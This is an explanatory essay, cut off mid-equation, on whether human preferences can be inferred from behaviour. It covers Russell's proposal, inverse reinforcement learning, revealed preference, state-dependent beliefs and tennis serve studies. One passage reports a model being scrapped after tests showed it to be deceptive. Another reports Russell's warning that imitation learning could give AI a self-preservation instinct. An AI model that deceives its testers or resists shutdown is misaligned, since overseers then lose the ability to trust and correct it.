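# Can human preferences be identified from behaviour? Inferring what people want from many decisions, real and fictional

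## The proposal and the terms it needs

Preference inference means trying to work out what people want from what they do. Economists have long done this with purchases, and since the late 1990s computer scientists have tried to do it with longer chains of actions, such as driving across a town or cooking a meal. Computer scientists are interested because an artificial intelligence (AI) system built to pursue an objective will pursue the one its designers wrote down, and nobody knows how to write down an objective that covers everything people care about. Some researchers therefore propose that AI systems should learn what people want from behaviour, including behaviour described in books or recorded on film. This can work only if behaviour contains enough information to identify what people want.

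Its best-known advocate is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a widely used AI textbook. In *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, a 2020 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Russell described someone who walks up to a cash machine, presses some buttons and takes the money. Onlookers see a person getting money out, without first registering arm movements and working out their purpose. But they can be wrong, because the person may be a thief who has worked out a secret key sequence. If the person steps back and repeats the whole thing, an onlooker might suspect a trick for getting around the limit on each withdrawal. Then the onlooker notices someone with a camera and realises that the person is an actor playing a scene.

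The three people make the same movements but want different things, and describing the difference takes a few terms. A *preference* is a ranking of outcomes by how much a person wants them. The customer ranks cash in hand above cash in the bank, while the actor wants a good take and may not care about the banknotes. A utility function or a reward function expresses such a ranking in numbers. A *reward function* gives each action in each state a number for how much the person wants it at that moment. Russell's *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* uses backgammon as an example. Every move before the last earns zero, and the end of the game earns between −192 and +192, depending on the kind of win and the stakes. That short rule defines the task completely, even though the value of a position halfway through depends on all the dice rolls still to come. For a person in a garden, smelling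 a rose might earn a positive reward, though not the hundredth time in a row, and pricking a finger on a thorn might earn a negative one.

Rewards arrive one after another, so adding them up requires a *discount factor*, a number γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with the same reward now. A sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … is then worth r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now.

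The *environment* consists of the states a person can be in, the actions open to them, and a *transition rule*, which gives the probability that each action leads to each next state. At the cash machine, the states include "card inserted" and "PIN accepted", the actions are the buttons, and pressing "withdraw" usually leads to banknotes in the tray and occasionally to an error message. A *policy* specifies what a person does, or how often, in every state. The onlooker sees only a small part of it. The full policy would also cover what this person does when the machine swallows the card, or when a police officer joins the queue.

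The *behavioural model* is the assumed rule that turns preferences into a policy, mistakes included. Under the simplest rule, people always choose the best available action. Under *noisy rationality*, they choose each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so they choose better options more often. A person facing two options then picks the better one about 73 per cent of the time if the values differ by one unit, and about 95 per cent of the time if they differ by three. Someone who sees a person mistype a PIN and concludes that it was a slip, rather than that the person wanted the machine to refuse, is using a behavioural model that allows for mistakes.

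*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from observed behaviour, given an environment and a behavioural model. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. Russell proposed the inverse version in 1998 and developed it with the computer scientist Andrew Ng. *The Specification Trap* (2025), a critique of the whole approach, defines it as inferring the reward function that would make the observed behaviour optimal, which assumes the faultless behavioural model. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) uses a more general notation, in which θ stands for what the person wants and the person's policy maps θ to actions. The observer sees the actions and has to infer θ from them.

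Russell's onlooker does this by revising a guess as evidence comes in, which is how the Bayesian version of inverse reinforcement learning works. The learner begins with a *prior*, the probabilities it gives to each hypothesis before seeing anything, and multiplies each by how probable the new observation would be if that hypothesis were true. In an invented example, the prior is 98 per cent customer, 1 per cent thief and 1 per cent actor, and the chance of doing the whole thing twice is 2 per cent for a customer, 50 per cent for a thief and 90 per cent for an actor. After the repeat, "customer" falls to 58 per cent, while "actor" rises to 27 and "thief" to 15. Then the camera appears. The chance of that is 95 per cent if the person is an actor and 0.1 per cent otherwise, so "actor" rises to 99.7 per cent.

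### Too little data, or data of the wrong kind

That calculation settled on one hypothesis because each new observation was more likely under it than under the others. Some observations, however, fit several hypotheses equally well. In 2020, Quanta Magazine described a two-armed robot called Gemini (unrelated to Google's AI models) in Scott Niekum's laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin. The robot watches a human lay a table and put a fork to the left of a plate. A single demonstration fits both the rule that forks go to the left of plates and the rule that forks go on that particular spot on the table. After a few more demonstrations, the laboratory's algorithms can pick out the pattern.

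The robot first has a problem of *estimation*, meaning that it has too little data and more of the same will help. But more demonstrations can help only if the plate moves between them. If the plate is bolted to the table, the two rules predict the same position for the fork in every demonstration. The robot then has a problem of *identification*, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind can't show which rule is correct.

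In Bayesian updating, each observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of its probabilities under them. Russell's thief uses a secret key sequence. If the thief instead had a stolen card and the right PIN, and behaved at the keypad just as the customer would, this ratio would be 1 every time for an observer who recorded only key presses and withdrawals. The odds started at 98 to 1 in favour of the customer, and they would still be 98 to 1 after a million withdrawals. A learner in that position could report great confidence in its answer, but all of that confidence would come from the prior.

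A preference is *identifiable*, or fully identified, from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would determine it uniquely, apart from differences that do not matter, such as the unit of measurement. Doubling every reward, for example, does not change how anyone ranks their options. A preference is *partially identified* if unlimited data would narrow it to a set of candidates but not to one. In the bolted-plate example, the demonstrations rule out "forks go on the right" but leave two possible rules. How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the robot does next. Either rule puts the fork in the correct place at the same table, but one of them may not at a new table where the plate is somewhere else.

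The phrase "of a given kind" matters because moving the plate, or asking the person who laid the table, would immediately settle a question that a million identical demonstrations could not. So anyone who claims that behaviour reveals preferences has to specify which behaviour, in which circumstances, and what else is already known.

### Russell's case for learning from the human record

Russell proposes that machines should aim at whatever people prefer, begin uncertain about what that is, and treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about it. He has argued in the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences that machines with fixed objectives will become untenable in real-world use because it is difficult to specify those objectives "completely and correctly". Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, gave Quanta Magazine an everyday example.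 People who are asked what they want from a self-driving car will answer "collision avoidance", but a car that pursues this above all goes too slowly and brakes so often that its passengers feel sick. Sadigh has sat in San Francisco traffic behind a self-driving car that had stopped for something like a plastic bag blowing in the wind.

Russell set out his reasons for optimism in a 2015 essay for Edge, a website where scientists write for the general public. The first is that there is plenty of evidence of what people do, in most writing, most film and most of what anyone sees at first hand. The *human record* here means everything people have done, written, filmed or said that a machine could examine. Russell calls it crucial that the record also includes people's attitudes to those actions. He compares it with customary international law, which is based on what states regularly do from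 a sense of obligation, not merely out of habit or convenience. Similarly, an observer can learn more about what people value from a film of a theft that includes the bystanders' reactions than from one that shows only the theft.

Russell's boldest reason is that learning human values does not seem "intrinsically harder than learning how the rest of the world works". On this view, what people want is one more fact about the world, and a machine that can work out the other facts can work out this one too. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has objected that even unlimited data would not show which parts of behaviour are goals and which are mistakes. Russell's essay adds that people share many values, so machines can pass on to each other what they learn, and that companies have good economic reasons to solve the problem. *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* gives the example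 of a domestic robot that cooks the family cat for dinner because it missed the cat's sentimental value, and says that one such incident would put the whole industry out of business. This economic incentive is a reason to expect people to try, but it does not affect whether the data would let them succeed.

Finally, Russell would give machines very broad priors about what people might value and make them averse to risk, so that they would talk with people at length and go through "our literature and history" before doing anything serious. He doesn't think any of this is easy in practice, and the same essay describes humans as "inconsistent, irrational, and weak-willed", with values that vary from region to region.

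Russell returned to literature in the 80,000 Hours interview. He said people learn about other people by reading novels and seeing what the characters choose, with motives that the author sometimes reveals and sometimes leaves the reader to work out. A machine could use this "wealth of information" to build a general prior about human preferences, then refine it for a particular person. It might learn that the person is a vegan, then that they voted for Donald Trump, and gradually form a more specific model as it tries to reconcile the two. Novels only need to show what people in general are likely to want, so that the machine's first guesses about a stranger are sensible.

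In 2026 Russell kept the principle that choices are evidence of preferences, but lowered his expectations of how fully machines could learn those preferences. In September he told the Existential Hope Podcast that people who make choices are "providing evidence about what we want the future to be like", as quoted in Antoine Buteau's *Lessons from Stuart Russell*. In October, after OpenAI had scrapped a model because tests showed it to be deceptive, he gave the interview behind The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to a Ukrainian report on the interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), Russell called building machines that know exactly what people want an unattainable goal, and regretted introducing the word "alignment". This departs less from his earlier work than it may seem to, because *Provably Beneficial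 Artificial Intelligence* had already allowed that a machine may never be certain about human values. Russell's preferred design stays uncertain and keeps consulting people, as in the games of *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), where a human and a robot work towards an objective that only the human knows at the start.

At a conference in India in November, he distinguished between learning from people and copying them, and warned that systems trained on human-produced data could pick up an instinct for self-preservation (Hindustan Times, *Imitation learning could give AI self-preservation instinct*, 2026). The Edge essay illustrates the distinction with a robot that watches its owner make coffee. The robot learns that the owner wants coffee in some circumstances, but it should not come to want coffee itself.

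### The argument in six premises

Set out step by step, the case for the human record needs six premises.

1. Behaviour comes from preferences stable enough to find.
2. The situations on record vary enough to separate rival preferences.
3. The observer knows what people believe, or can infer it.
4. The observer knows how people err, or can learn it.
5. People are alike enough for an observer to pool their decisions.
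6. The observer can correct the distortions of written and fictional sources.

Therefore the human record fixes human preferences closely enough to act on.

The conclusion requires less than full identification. A machine that had narrowed a person's preferences to a few possibilities that all favoured the same action would have enough information to take it. But the conclusion requires more than good prediction, because the customer and the thief with the stolen card are equally predictable at the keypad and a bank would like to treat them differently.

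The first premise is needed because a thousand observations of someone who wanted a different thing each time amount to only one observation of each want. In Quanta Magazine, Russell names changing preferences as one of the two main challenges to his programme, since people's minds change over a lifetime and with passing moods. The premise can still hold if preferences change in some pattern. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, for instance, lets the person's preference differ in every round of play, but it fixes the whole sequence before the first round, so nothing the machine does can alter what the person will want later.

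The preferences also have to exist. *The Specification Trap* points out that uncertainty about which utility function a person has is different from uncertainty about whether the person has one. A learner that considers only reward functions will infer one from any behaviour, even that of someone who decides by tossing coins. Giving each outcome a single number also assumes that the person can compare any two outcomes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) identifies this assumption, called completeness, in the usual models. Someone torn between a job abroad and staying near an ailing parent may rank neither above the other, and may not regard them as equally good either, since a slightly higher salary would not settle the choice.

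The bolted plate shows why the second premise is needed. If two preferences lead to the same behaviour in every recorded situation, an observer cannot tell them apart, however long the record is. The English owner's robot has the same problem. To learn that its owner wants tea in *all* circumstances, it has to observe more than breakfast, ideally including a few occasions when coffee was available and tea was inconvenient to make.

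Inferring what people want also requires considering their beliefs, because people act on the world as they believe it to be. Suppose a woman crosses the road to a cash machine that ran out of notes an hour ago. An observer who knows that she thinks it still has notes will infer that she wants money, but one who assumes she knows it is empty will have to infer some other want, such as a walk. Almost any action can be explained by either an ordinary want and a false belief or a strange want and a true one. An observer who is free to choose the beliefs therefore has a good deal of freedom in choosing the wants.

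Much the same goes for mistakes. When two people play chess, Russell says, one of them usually loses, "but not on purpose!" An observer who assumed faultless play would have to read the loser's blunders as attempts to lose. To recognise that the loser wanted to win, the observer must know something about how far ahead people can calculate and what they tend to overlook. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* accordingly describes a person by both their taste and the degree to which their rationality is limited. The robot sees only the choices that the two jointly produce. Russell thinks machines could learn from irrational behaviour only with much better cognitive models of humans than now exist. The fourth premise is that such models can be obtained, either from psychology or from the record itself.

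No one makes enough decisions in a lifetime for a machine to infer all their preferences from those decisions alone. Most people will never choose between two cancer treatments, let alone two national policies, so a machine helping them choose would have to rely on what others chose. This is why the proposal needs the general prior and the fifth premise. Pooling is safe for wants that nearly everyone shares, such as not being in pain. Where people differ, it can produce a preference that no one holds. For example, averaging a household of devoted coffee drinkers with one of devoted tea drinkers suggests a person who doesn't mind which they drink. Russell acknowledges that people differ in their values and circumstances and that some are evil, so a machine would also have to decide whose wants to leave out.

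The sixth premise is included because much of the record is writing and film. People who write down what they did leave some things out and make others sound better, and novelists invent choices to keep readers interested. A character's decision is therefore only indirect evidence about people, since the author had their own reasons for writing it. Russell's actor illustrates the difficulty. An onlooker in the street discovers the truth by noticing the camera. A machine that learns from the finished film has no such clue, because the camera is not in the shot and the film shows only a customer taking out money.

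## What single choices reveal about wants and beliefs

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed studying consumers through their purchases alone, without any theory of what goes on in their heads. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another would have cost no more, the shopper likes the first basket at least as much as the second. Economists call this *revealed preference*. This setting is the most favourable one for Russell's proposal because each choice stands alone, the observer knows the options, and the shopper makes no mistakes.

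In that setting, a few choices quickly narrow down the possible rankings. There are 24 ways to rank four drinks without ties. If someone chooses tea over coffee, 12 rankings are left. If the same person chooses coffee over cocoa, only four are left, since tea must also rank above cocoa. Two further choices, coffee over juice and juice over cocoa, leave a single ranking. The observer has seen choices between four of the six possible pairs and can infer the other two, assuming that preferences don't form a cycle or change from one choice to the next.

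Testing for circular preferences is a little harder with shoppers, because they choose among all the baskets they can afford. Suppose coffee costs £2 and tea £1 in the first week, and the prices swap in the second. Someone buys four coffees and a tea in the first week, then one coffee and four teas in the second, spending £9 each time. The second basket would have cost only £6 in the first week, and the first basket only £6 in the second, so each week the shopper could have bought the other basket and had £3 left to spend. If the shopper likes having more, each basket must therefore rank above the other, which no utility function can represent.

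Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a finite list of prices and purchases contains no circles of this sort, of any length, then some utility function explains every purchase. This function can always be a conventional one, which rises with every good and in which extra units never add more than earlier ones did. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019) point out in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* that no such list could therefore show that a shopper's utility function has a different shape.

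Choices can pass Afriat's test without identifying the shopper's preferences. Suppose the shopper had mostly bought whichever drink was cheaper, with one coffee and four teas in the first week and four coffees and one tea in the second. Each week, the chosen basket would have cost £6 and the other £9. These purchases are consistent, but we can't tell from them which basket the shopper prefers.

More purchases at other prices would help, and in the 1970s Andreu Mas-Colell worked out when they would be enough to identify the shopper's preferences. As Chambers and colleagues summarise the result, the shopper's purchases must not change too abruptly with income, and a technical condition must hold at the boundary. Then any preferences that fit a rich enough sequence of purchases converge to a single preference, which explains what the shopper would buy at every price and income.

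### Recovering a ranking from pairs

Chambers and colleagues study a simpler experiment, without budgets. Alice offers Bob two options at a time and records which he takes. She wants to approximate his ranking of all the options, including ones she has never offered him. Her first difficulty is that total indifference fits any data she could collect, because if Bob were indifferent between all the options, he could have chosen either one in every pair.

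To exclude this, the theorem requires preferences to be *locally strict*. Whenever Bob finds one option at least as good as another, there must be a pair of options very close to those two in which he strictly prefers the first. This rules out broad regions in which he is indifferent. Alice must also start with a restricted class of preferences that contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. Without this restriction, she may never learn what Bob prefers. Suppose the options run from 0 to 1, Bob prefers larger numbers, and Alice never offers him 0. A rival hypothesis is that he likes 0 as much as 1, with his liking falling steeply just above 0 and then climbing again. However many choices Alice has seen, this hypothesis fits them all if the dip is close enough to 0, so she never learns that Bob likes 0 least.

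The last requirement is that the experiment include options arbitrarily close to every possible option, and that Alice eventually offer Bob every pair of the options she uses. If all the requirements are met, any preferences from her class that fit Bob's choices converge to the same one. Alice can also allow for mistakes if she draws the options at random and Bob is more likely than not to take the one he prefers. She then chooses the preference that counts the fewest of his choices as mistakes, and in the long run it will be his. She doesn't need to know how often he makes mistakes or on which pairs. The result doesn't cover some systematic errors, where people choose the worse option more often than not in certain kinds of situation.

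How quickly Alice learns depends on how much she assumes. Suppose she wants to know how much a traveller would pay to save an hour, and assumes it is a fixed sum between £0 and £32. She offers a train that arrives an hour earlier for £16 more, and the traveller takes it. At £24 the traveller refuses. After ten offers, each at the midpoint of the remaining range, she knows the value to within about 3 pence. But if an hour is worth more on the way to a funeral than on the way home from one, her figure applies only to the journeys she asked about.

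In the record of human choices, no one like Alice selects which pairs of options people face. People mostly choose among options they have sought out or can afford, so many pairs never come up. The theorem is still encouraging for the proposal, because it shows that preferences can be recovered from finite data despite ordinary carelessness, as long as the choices cover enough of the possible pairs.

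### What gambles add

A ranking doesn't show how much more a person wants one thing than another. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 for tea, coffee and cocoa give the same order as 300, 2 and 1. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that choices between gambles with known odds can distinguish these two cases. If a person's choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions, they choose as if they were calculating the *expected utility* of each gamble, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability, and picking the gamble with the highest.

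An observer can measure coffee on this scale by setting tea at 1 and cocoa at 0, then offering the person a choice between coffee for certain and a gamble that gives tea with probability *p* and cocoa otherwise. If the person is indifferent when *p* is 0.5, coffee has a utility of 0.5, as the first set of numbers implies. Under the second set, the person would be indifferent at about 0.003. Utility is therefore identifiable up to its unit and zero point, which the observer fixed arbitrarily by choosing the values 1 and 0, just as the numbers given to water's freezing and boiling points fix a temperature scale.

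Chambers and colleagues show that if Bob maximises expected utility, Alice can recover his whole preference over gambles from his choices within a small region of them, such as those with roughly even odds, because he makes the same trade-offs everywhere. She needs more choices to reach the same accuracy as the number of prizes grows. But many people don't maximise expected utility when they face the puzzles that Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg devised in the 1950s and 1960s.

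### Why bets do not separate beliefs from values

In the examples so far, the odds were printed on the ticket. In most of life people must estimate the odds themselves, which makes the third premise, that the observer knows or can infer what people believe, hard to satisfy.

Suppose someone would rather have 10 dollars if it rains tomorrow than 10 dollars if it stays dry. They may think rain is 60 per cent likely and value money equally in both cases. The two prizes are then worth 0.6 and 0.4, a ratio of 1.5. Or they may think rain is only 40 per cent likely but value money 2.25 times as much when it rains, because they would have to pay for a taxi. The prizes are then worth 0.4 × 2.25 = 0.9 and 0.6, which is the same ratio. Other bets on the weather would not show which explanation is right. Any bet that pays one sum in the rain and another in the dry has an expected utility 1.5 times as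 high under the second explanation as under the first, so both explanations rank all such bets in the same order.

There is nothing special about 40 per cent. A person who thought rain only 10 per cent likely, and valued money 13.5 times as much when it came, would bet in the same way too. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives the general form. If *p* is the probability of a state of the world and *u* the utility of a prize, then for any other probability *q* above zero,

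*p* × *u* = *q* × (*p*/*q*) × *u*.

An observer can therefore replace each state's probability *p* with a different probability *q*, multiply the utility of prizes in that state by *p*/*q*, and predict the same choices. Bets identify the product of probability and utility, but not either factor alone. This is the problem of *state-dependent utility*, in which a prize's utility may depend on which state of the world occurs.

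The same choices can suggest different beliefs depending on which currency an observer counts in. In an example that Baccelli takes from the statistician Mark Schervish and colleagues, two currencies will trade one for one if the government wins an election, but the second will be worth twice as much as the first if the opposition wins. A voter is indifferent between receiving a prize in the first currency if the government wins and receiving the same prize if the opposition wins. An observer who counts in that currency concludes that the voter gives each side a 50 per cent chance. An observer who counts in the second finds that the voter values a prize on the opposition twice as highly as an equal prize on the government, and concludes that the voter gives the opposition two chances in three.

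A machine that merely copied people's bets would not need to separate their wants from their beliefs, but one that combined their wants with its own better information would. Suppose it chooses between the two rain prizes for someone and has a reliable forecast of a 35 per cent chance of rain. If money is worth the same to that person in all weathers, the machine should take the prize for a dry day, which has an expected value of 0.65 against 0.35 for the rain prize. If money is worth 2.25 times as much to them in the rain, it should take the rain prize, whose expected value rises to 0.79.

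Leonard Savage's theorem of 1954, the standard account of how choices reveal beliefs, avoids this ambiguity only by assuming that the utility of a prize is the same in every state. Under that assumption, choices that meet Savage's conditions determine exactly one probability for each event, along with a utility function fixed up to unit and zero point. The assumption rules out the second reading of the rain bets, and no bet can test it. The economist Edi Karni, whom Baccelli quotes, calls it a convention that the axioms do not imply.

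Some kinds of state-dependence can be detected because they violate Savage's axioms. In letters to Savage, Robert Aumann raised the problem using the case of a Mr Smith, whose wife faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her. In Baccelli's *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (2015), Mr Smith is a surgeon who thinks her chances are even, and his wife wants to learn his expert opinion from his bets. Suppose that losing her would make him more cautious, so that a sum of money would be worth only its square root to him. With 100 at stake, he prefers a bet on an event that has a 10 per cent chance and can happen only if she survives to a bet on her death. With 9 at stake, he prefers the bet on her death. His preference between the two bets changes with the stakes, which violates Savage's fourth postulate. If losing her would instead make him renounce the world and regard money as a burden,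 his preferences would violate the third. He would rather have nothing than a prize payable on her death, as if her death were less likely than an impossible event.

If Mr Smith would simply care half as much about money after her death, he passes both tests. But his bets favour her survival by two to one, so Savage's method gives 67 per cent as his estimate of her chances when he really thinks they are 50. She may go ahead with the operation because of that figure. Baccelli also describes an expert who is sure that a candidate will win an election but considers the result such a disaster that no prize would matter afterwards, so anyone who followed the expert's bets would back the loser.

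### Ways of pinning beliefs down

Frank Ramsey's version of the betting method, from the 1920s, relied on finding an event that the person doesn't care about either way. Baccelli replies that choices alone can't show that an event is neutral, so anyone using the method has to assume what they need to prove. Even a neutral coin toss would not settle the rain example, because the person would still receive a prize for heads on either a wet day or a dry one.

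Other economists add questions about imaginary situations. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, required people's actual preferences to agree with those they would have under hypothetical odds. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) pointed out that this doesn't guarantee a unique answer, because the hypothetical odds are chosen arbitrarily. A scheme by Karni and Schmeidler, restated in *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), does better by also having people rank lotteries whose outcomes are pairs of a state and a prize. For example, a person might be asked whether they would rather have the 10 dollars in the rain or in the dry if both were equally likely. Someone who values money equally in any weather won't mind, while someone who has to pay for a taxi when it rains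 will choose the rain. Once these answers show how much the person values money in each state, their ordinary bets show how likely they think rain is.

Nobody can really offer such a lottery, because nobody can set the odds of rain. People have to imagine what they would choose, and Baccelli argues that any complete solution must go beyond actual choices in this way. In a later paper, Baccelli finds some exceptions. If a person can influence an event, its odds depend on what they do, and a single set of multipliers may not compensate for all the different odds. The person's beliefs can then be identified if their options include at least as many independent sets of odds as there are states, and if the value of a prize doesn't also depend on which option they chose. Beliefs can also be identifiable for people who don't maximise expected utility, such as those who judge each bet by the worst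 of several estimates. The problem remains for expected-utility maximisers who can't influence events, which is the usual model of rational choice.

This helps Russell's proposal in one way, because the human record contains far more than bets. Forecasts, diaries and quarrels often include what people think will happen, and a surgeon's wife could also ask the surgeon directly. But the observer then relies on what people say and has to judge when they are being frank.

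According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), economists with only behaviour to go on usually make one of two assumptions. The more common one is *rational expectations*, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Under this assumption, if it rains on 40 per cent of such days, the person in the example believes that rain is 40 per cent likely and must therefore value money more when it rains. The alternative is to assume the reward is known and infer the beliefs. If the person values money equally in all weather, they must think rain is 60 per cent likely.

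### The beliefs and tastes of tennis players

Professional tennis ought to suit both assumptions. Players have strong reasons to want to win, and they hit the same few kinds of serve thousands of times and see the results immediately. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) used a crowdsourced database of matches that records whether each serve went to the receiver's left, right or body. They assumed that servers want only to win the service game. They then worked out what beliefs about the chances of landing each serve and winning the rally that followed would make the servers' actual choices the best ones.

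Those beliefs turned out to be too pessimistic. Andy Murray's serving against Novak Djokovic makes sense as a plan for the whole game only if Murray expected to win about 58 per cent of his service games, but he won 72 per cent. Models in which servers think only about the current point or serve usually fitted better, but Anderson and colleagues still attribute the lost points mainly to mistaken beliefs rather than poor calculation. The losses were large. They estimate that Rafael Nadal could have raised his chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71 to 91.5 per cent by choosing better directions, as long as Djokovic did not adapt. If even professional tennis players lack rational expectations about their serves, it is hardly safe to assume that people choosing a mortgage or a cancer treatment for the first time have rational expectations about their options.

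Whether tennis players fail to mix their serves well depends on the details of the model. A server who mixes directions well should win equally often with each, since otherwise they would gain by using the better one more. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play*, examined nearly half a million serves and found that men's win rates fit this prediction very closely, and women's somewhat less so. Anderson and colleagues attribute much of the difference between the two studies' findings to "muscle memory", because in their model the odds depend on where the last two first serves went. They reject equal chances of winning the point for nine of ten pairings of top players when the model includes this effect, but for only two when it doesn't.

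Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, used the same database but made a different assumption about what players want. The paper studies how much risk players take when they serve, and finds that they serve more cautiously than would be best for winning points. Dupuy assumes that they optimise perfectly and infers that they enjoy winning by rallies. The estimated taste for rallies is positive for 119 of 151 players, and statistically significant for 76 of them. It lowers a player's chance of winning each point on serve by about 0.4 percentage points, which reduces expected prize money at a Grand Slam tournament by about $33,000.

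Both studies may be right, since one concerns direction and the other risk. But overcautious servers might equally have an exaggerated fear of faults, which their serves alone cannot rule out. Dupuy therefore looks for support in psychological research on absorbing activities and in players' remarks about enjoying themselves. Dupuy also notes that top players spend about 90 per cent of their training on baseline rallies, although servers win roughly 45 per cent of their points with unreturned serves. That might show either a love of rallies or a mistaken belief that rallies decide matches.

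### What counts as the same option

A point won with an ace counts the same on the scoreboard as a point won after twenty strokes. Dupuy's players can look like perfect optimisers only because the model treats the two points as different outcomes. Every result in revealed preference depends on similar decisions about which outcomes count as different, and the observer has to make them before seeing any choices.

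In a classic example from the economist Amartya Sen, a dinner guest who likes apples declines the last one in the bowl to avoid being rude, but would have taken one from a full bowl. An observer who describes the options only as "an apple" and "no apple" will find that the guest prefers each to the other and, if they allow for mistakes, may treat one of the choices as an error. The choices are consistent if the observer counts "the last apple" as a separate option.

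Redescribing the options this way can make any set of choices consistent. The shopper who bought mostly the more expensive drink each week becomes consistent if coffee in the first week and coffee in the second are different goods. But if every situation creates a new option, no choice is evidence about any other, and even a million observations don't help predict the next one. Coarser descriptions let the observer generalise, but then good manners count as a mistake.

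As a middle course, the philosopher John Broome has proposed counting two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Whether taking an apple is rude would then count as a difference, but the date normally wouldn't. This gives sensible answers, but the observer must know what is worth caring about before inferring what anyone cares about.

Another reply is to describe options by features they share with others, such as being an apple, being the last one or having the host look on. A refusal of the last apple is then evidence about choices involving the last biscuit or the last seat on the bus, and the observer can test each feature separately. If the guest eats the last apple when alone in the kitchen, the host's presence mattered. But the observer still has to choose the list of features, and with a long enough list every situation again has its own combination.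 Chambers and colleagues face a version of this problem when they assume that Bob treats nearby options alike. Closeness is clear for amounts of tea but less clear for apples, because going from one apple to two adds as much fruit as going from two to three, yet only the first difference matters to the guest.

The human record helps here because it includes people's descriptions of their options. A machine trained only on recordings of people taking food from bowls would have to infer that it matters whether a piece is the last one, while one trained on a few novels or etiquette books would already have that information. The second machine still couldn't tell from one refusal whether a particular guest was being polite or just wasn't hungry. To find out, someone would have to refill the bowl and see whether the guest then took a piece.

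## Why one environment leaves the reward open

The guest who refuses the last apple may also want to be invited again. Most actions affect what happens later, so an observer has to work out how much of an action's appeal comes from what it brings now and how much from what it makes possible later. Someone who takes the 7.40 train every weekday may enjoy the ride or may only want to be at the office by nine, and the ticket records would be the same either way. This problem did not arise when Alice offered Bob pairs of options, because his choices did not affect anything later.

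According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021), Russell observed in 1998 that inverse reinforcement learning has no unique solution, even for an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every state. Suppose the person always takes the best available action. As with Bob, total indifference fits whatever they do, so a reward function that gives every action the same number is always one solution. Another gives 1 to whatever the person does in each state and 0 to everything else, as if they wanted only to behave as they already do.

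In 2000, Ng and Russell worked out which rewards fit the behaviour of a person who makes no mistakes and whose reward depends only on the state they are in. They proposed choosing the one under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. According to Rawat and Rust, later researchers showed that this choice amounts to adopting a prior that favours rewards concentrated in a few places. The procedure produces a single answer only because this prior selects among rewards that fit the behaviour equally well.

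A person's preferences are easier to infer if they sometimes make mistakes. Someone who never makes mistakes takes the better of two options every time, whether it is slightly or vastly better, so their choices don't show the size of the difference. A noisily rational person makes fewer mistakes when the difference is larger, so how often they take the better option shows how much more they value it. Cao and colleagues therefore studied noisily rational people, and described exactly what their behaviour leaves open about the reward.

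### Deposits and refunds

Part of the answer dates from 1999, when Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell were looking for ways to give a learning machine hints without changing what it finally learns to do. Their method, *potential shaping*, gives every state an arbitrary number, its potential. At each step, it adds the potential of the state the person is leaving to their reward and subtracts γ times the potential of the state they are entering.

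Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and a state has a potential of 10. Shaping subtracts 9 from the reward for entering that state and adds 10 to the reward for leaving it one step later. Discounted back to the time of entry, the 10 is worth 9, so the two changes cancel. The same happens at every state the person enters, whatever route they take. Only the amount added for leaving the starting state remains, and the person gets that whatever they do. Shaping therefore adds the same amount to the value of every plan and doesn't change their ranking.

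This is convenient for someone training a machine but not for someone observing a person. If deposits and refunds never change what people do, their behaviour can't show whether these are part of what they want.

### What the policy leaves free

Cao and colleagues' main result follows from three equations. The value of an action, *Q*, is its immediate reward *f* plus the discounted value of the states it may lead to:

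*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *f*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *T*(*s′*|*s*, *a*) *V*(*s′*).

Here *T* is the transition rule, the sum runs over the possible next states *s′*, and *V*(*s′*) is what the person's future is worth from *s′* onwards. A noisily rational person takes action *a* in state *s* with probability

π(*a*|*s*) = exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)/λ) / Σ exp(*Q*(*s*, *b*)/λ),

where the sum runs over all the available actions *b*, and λ sets the amount of noise. When λ is close to 0 the person almost always takes the best action, and when it is very large they choose almost at random. Finally, the value of being in a state is

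*V*(*s*) = λ log Σ exp(*Q*(*s*, *b*)/λ).

This is slightly more than the value of the best action. With two equally good actions and λ = 1, it exceeds the value of either by log 2, or about 0.693. Economists explain the surplus by supposing that on any given day one of the two actions appeals a little more, for reasons the observer can't see, and the person takes that one. Computer scientists usually treat it as a bonus for behaving unpredictably. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the two explanations imply identical behaviour, so an observer couldn't tell them apart from data on what people do.

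The bottom of the fraction in the second equation equals exp(*V*(*s*)/λ). Taking logarithms therefore gives λ log π(*a*|*s*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*). Replacing *Q* with its definition and rearranging gives

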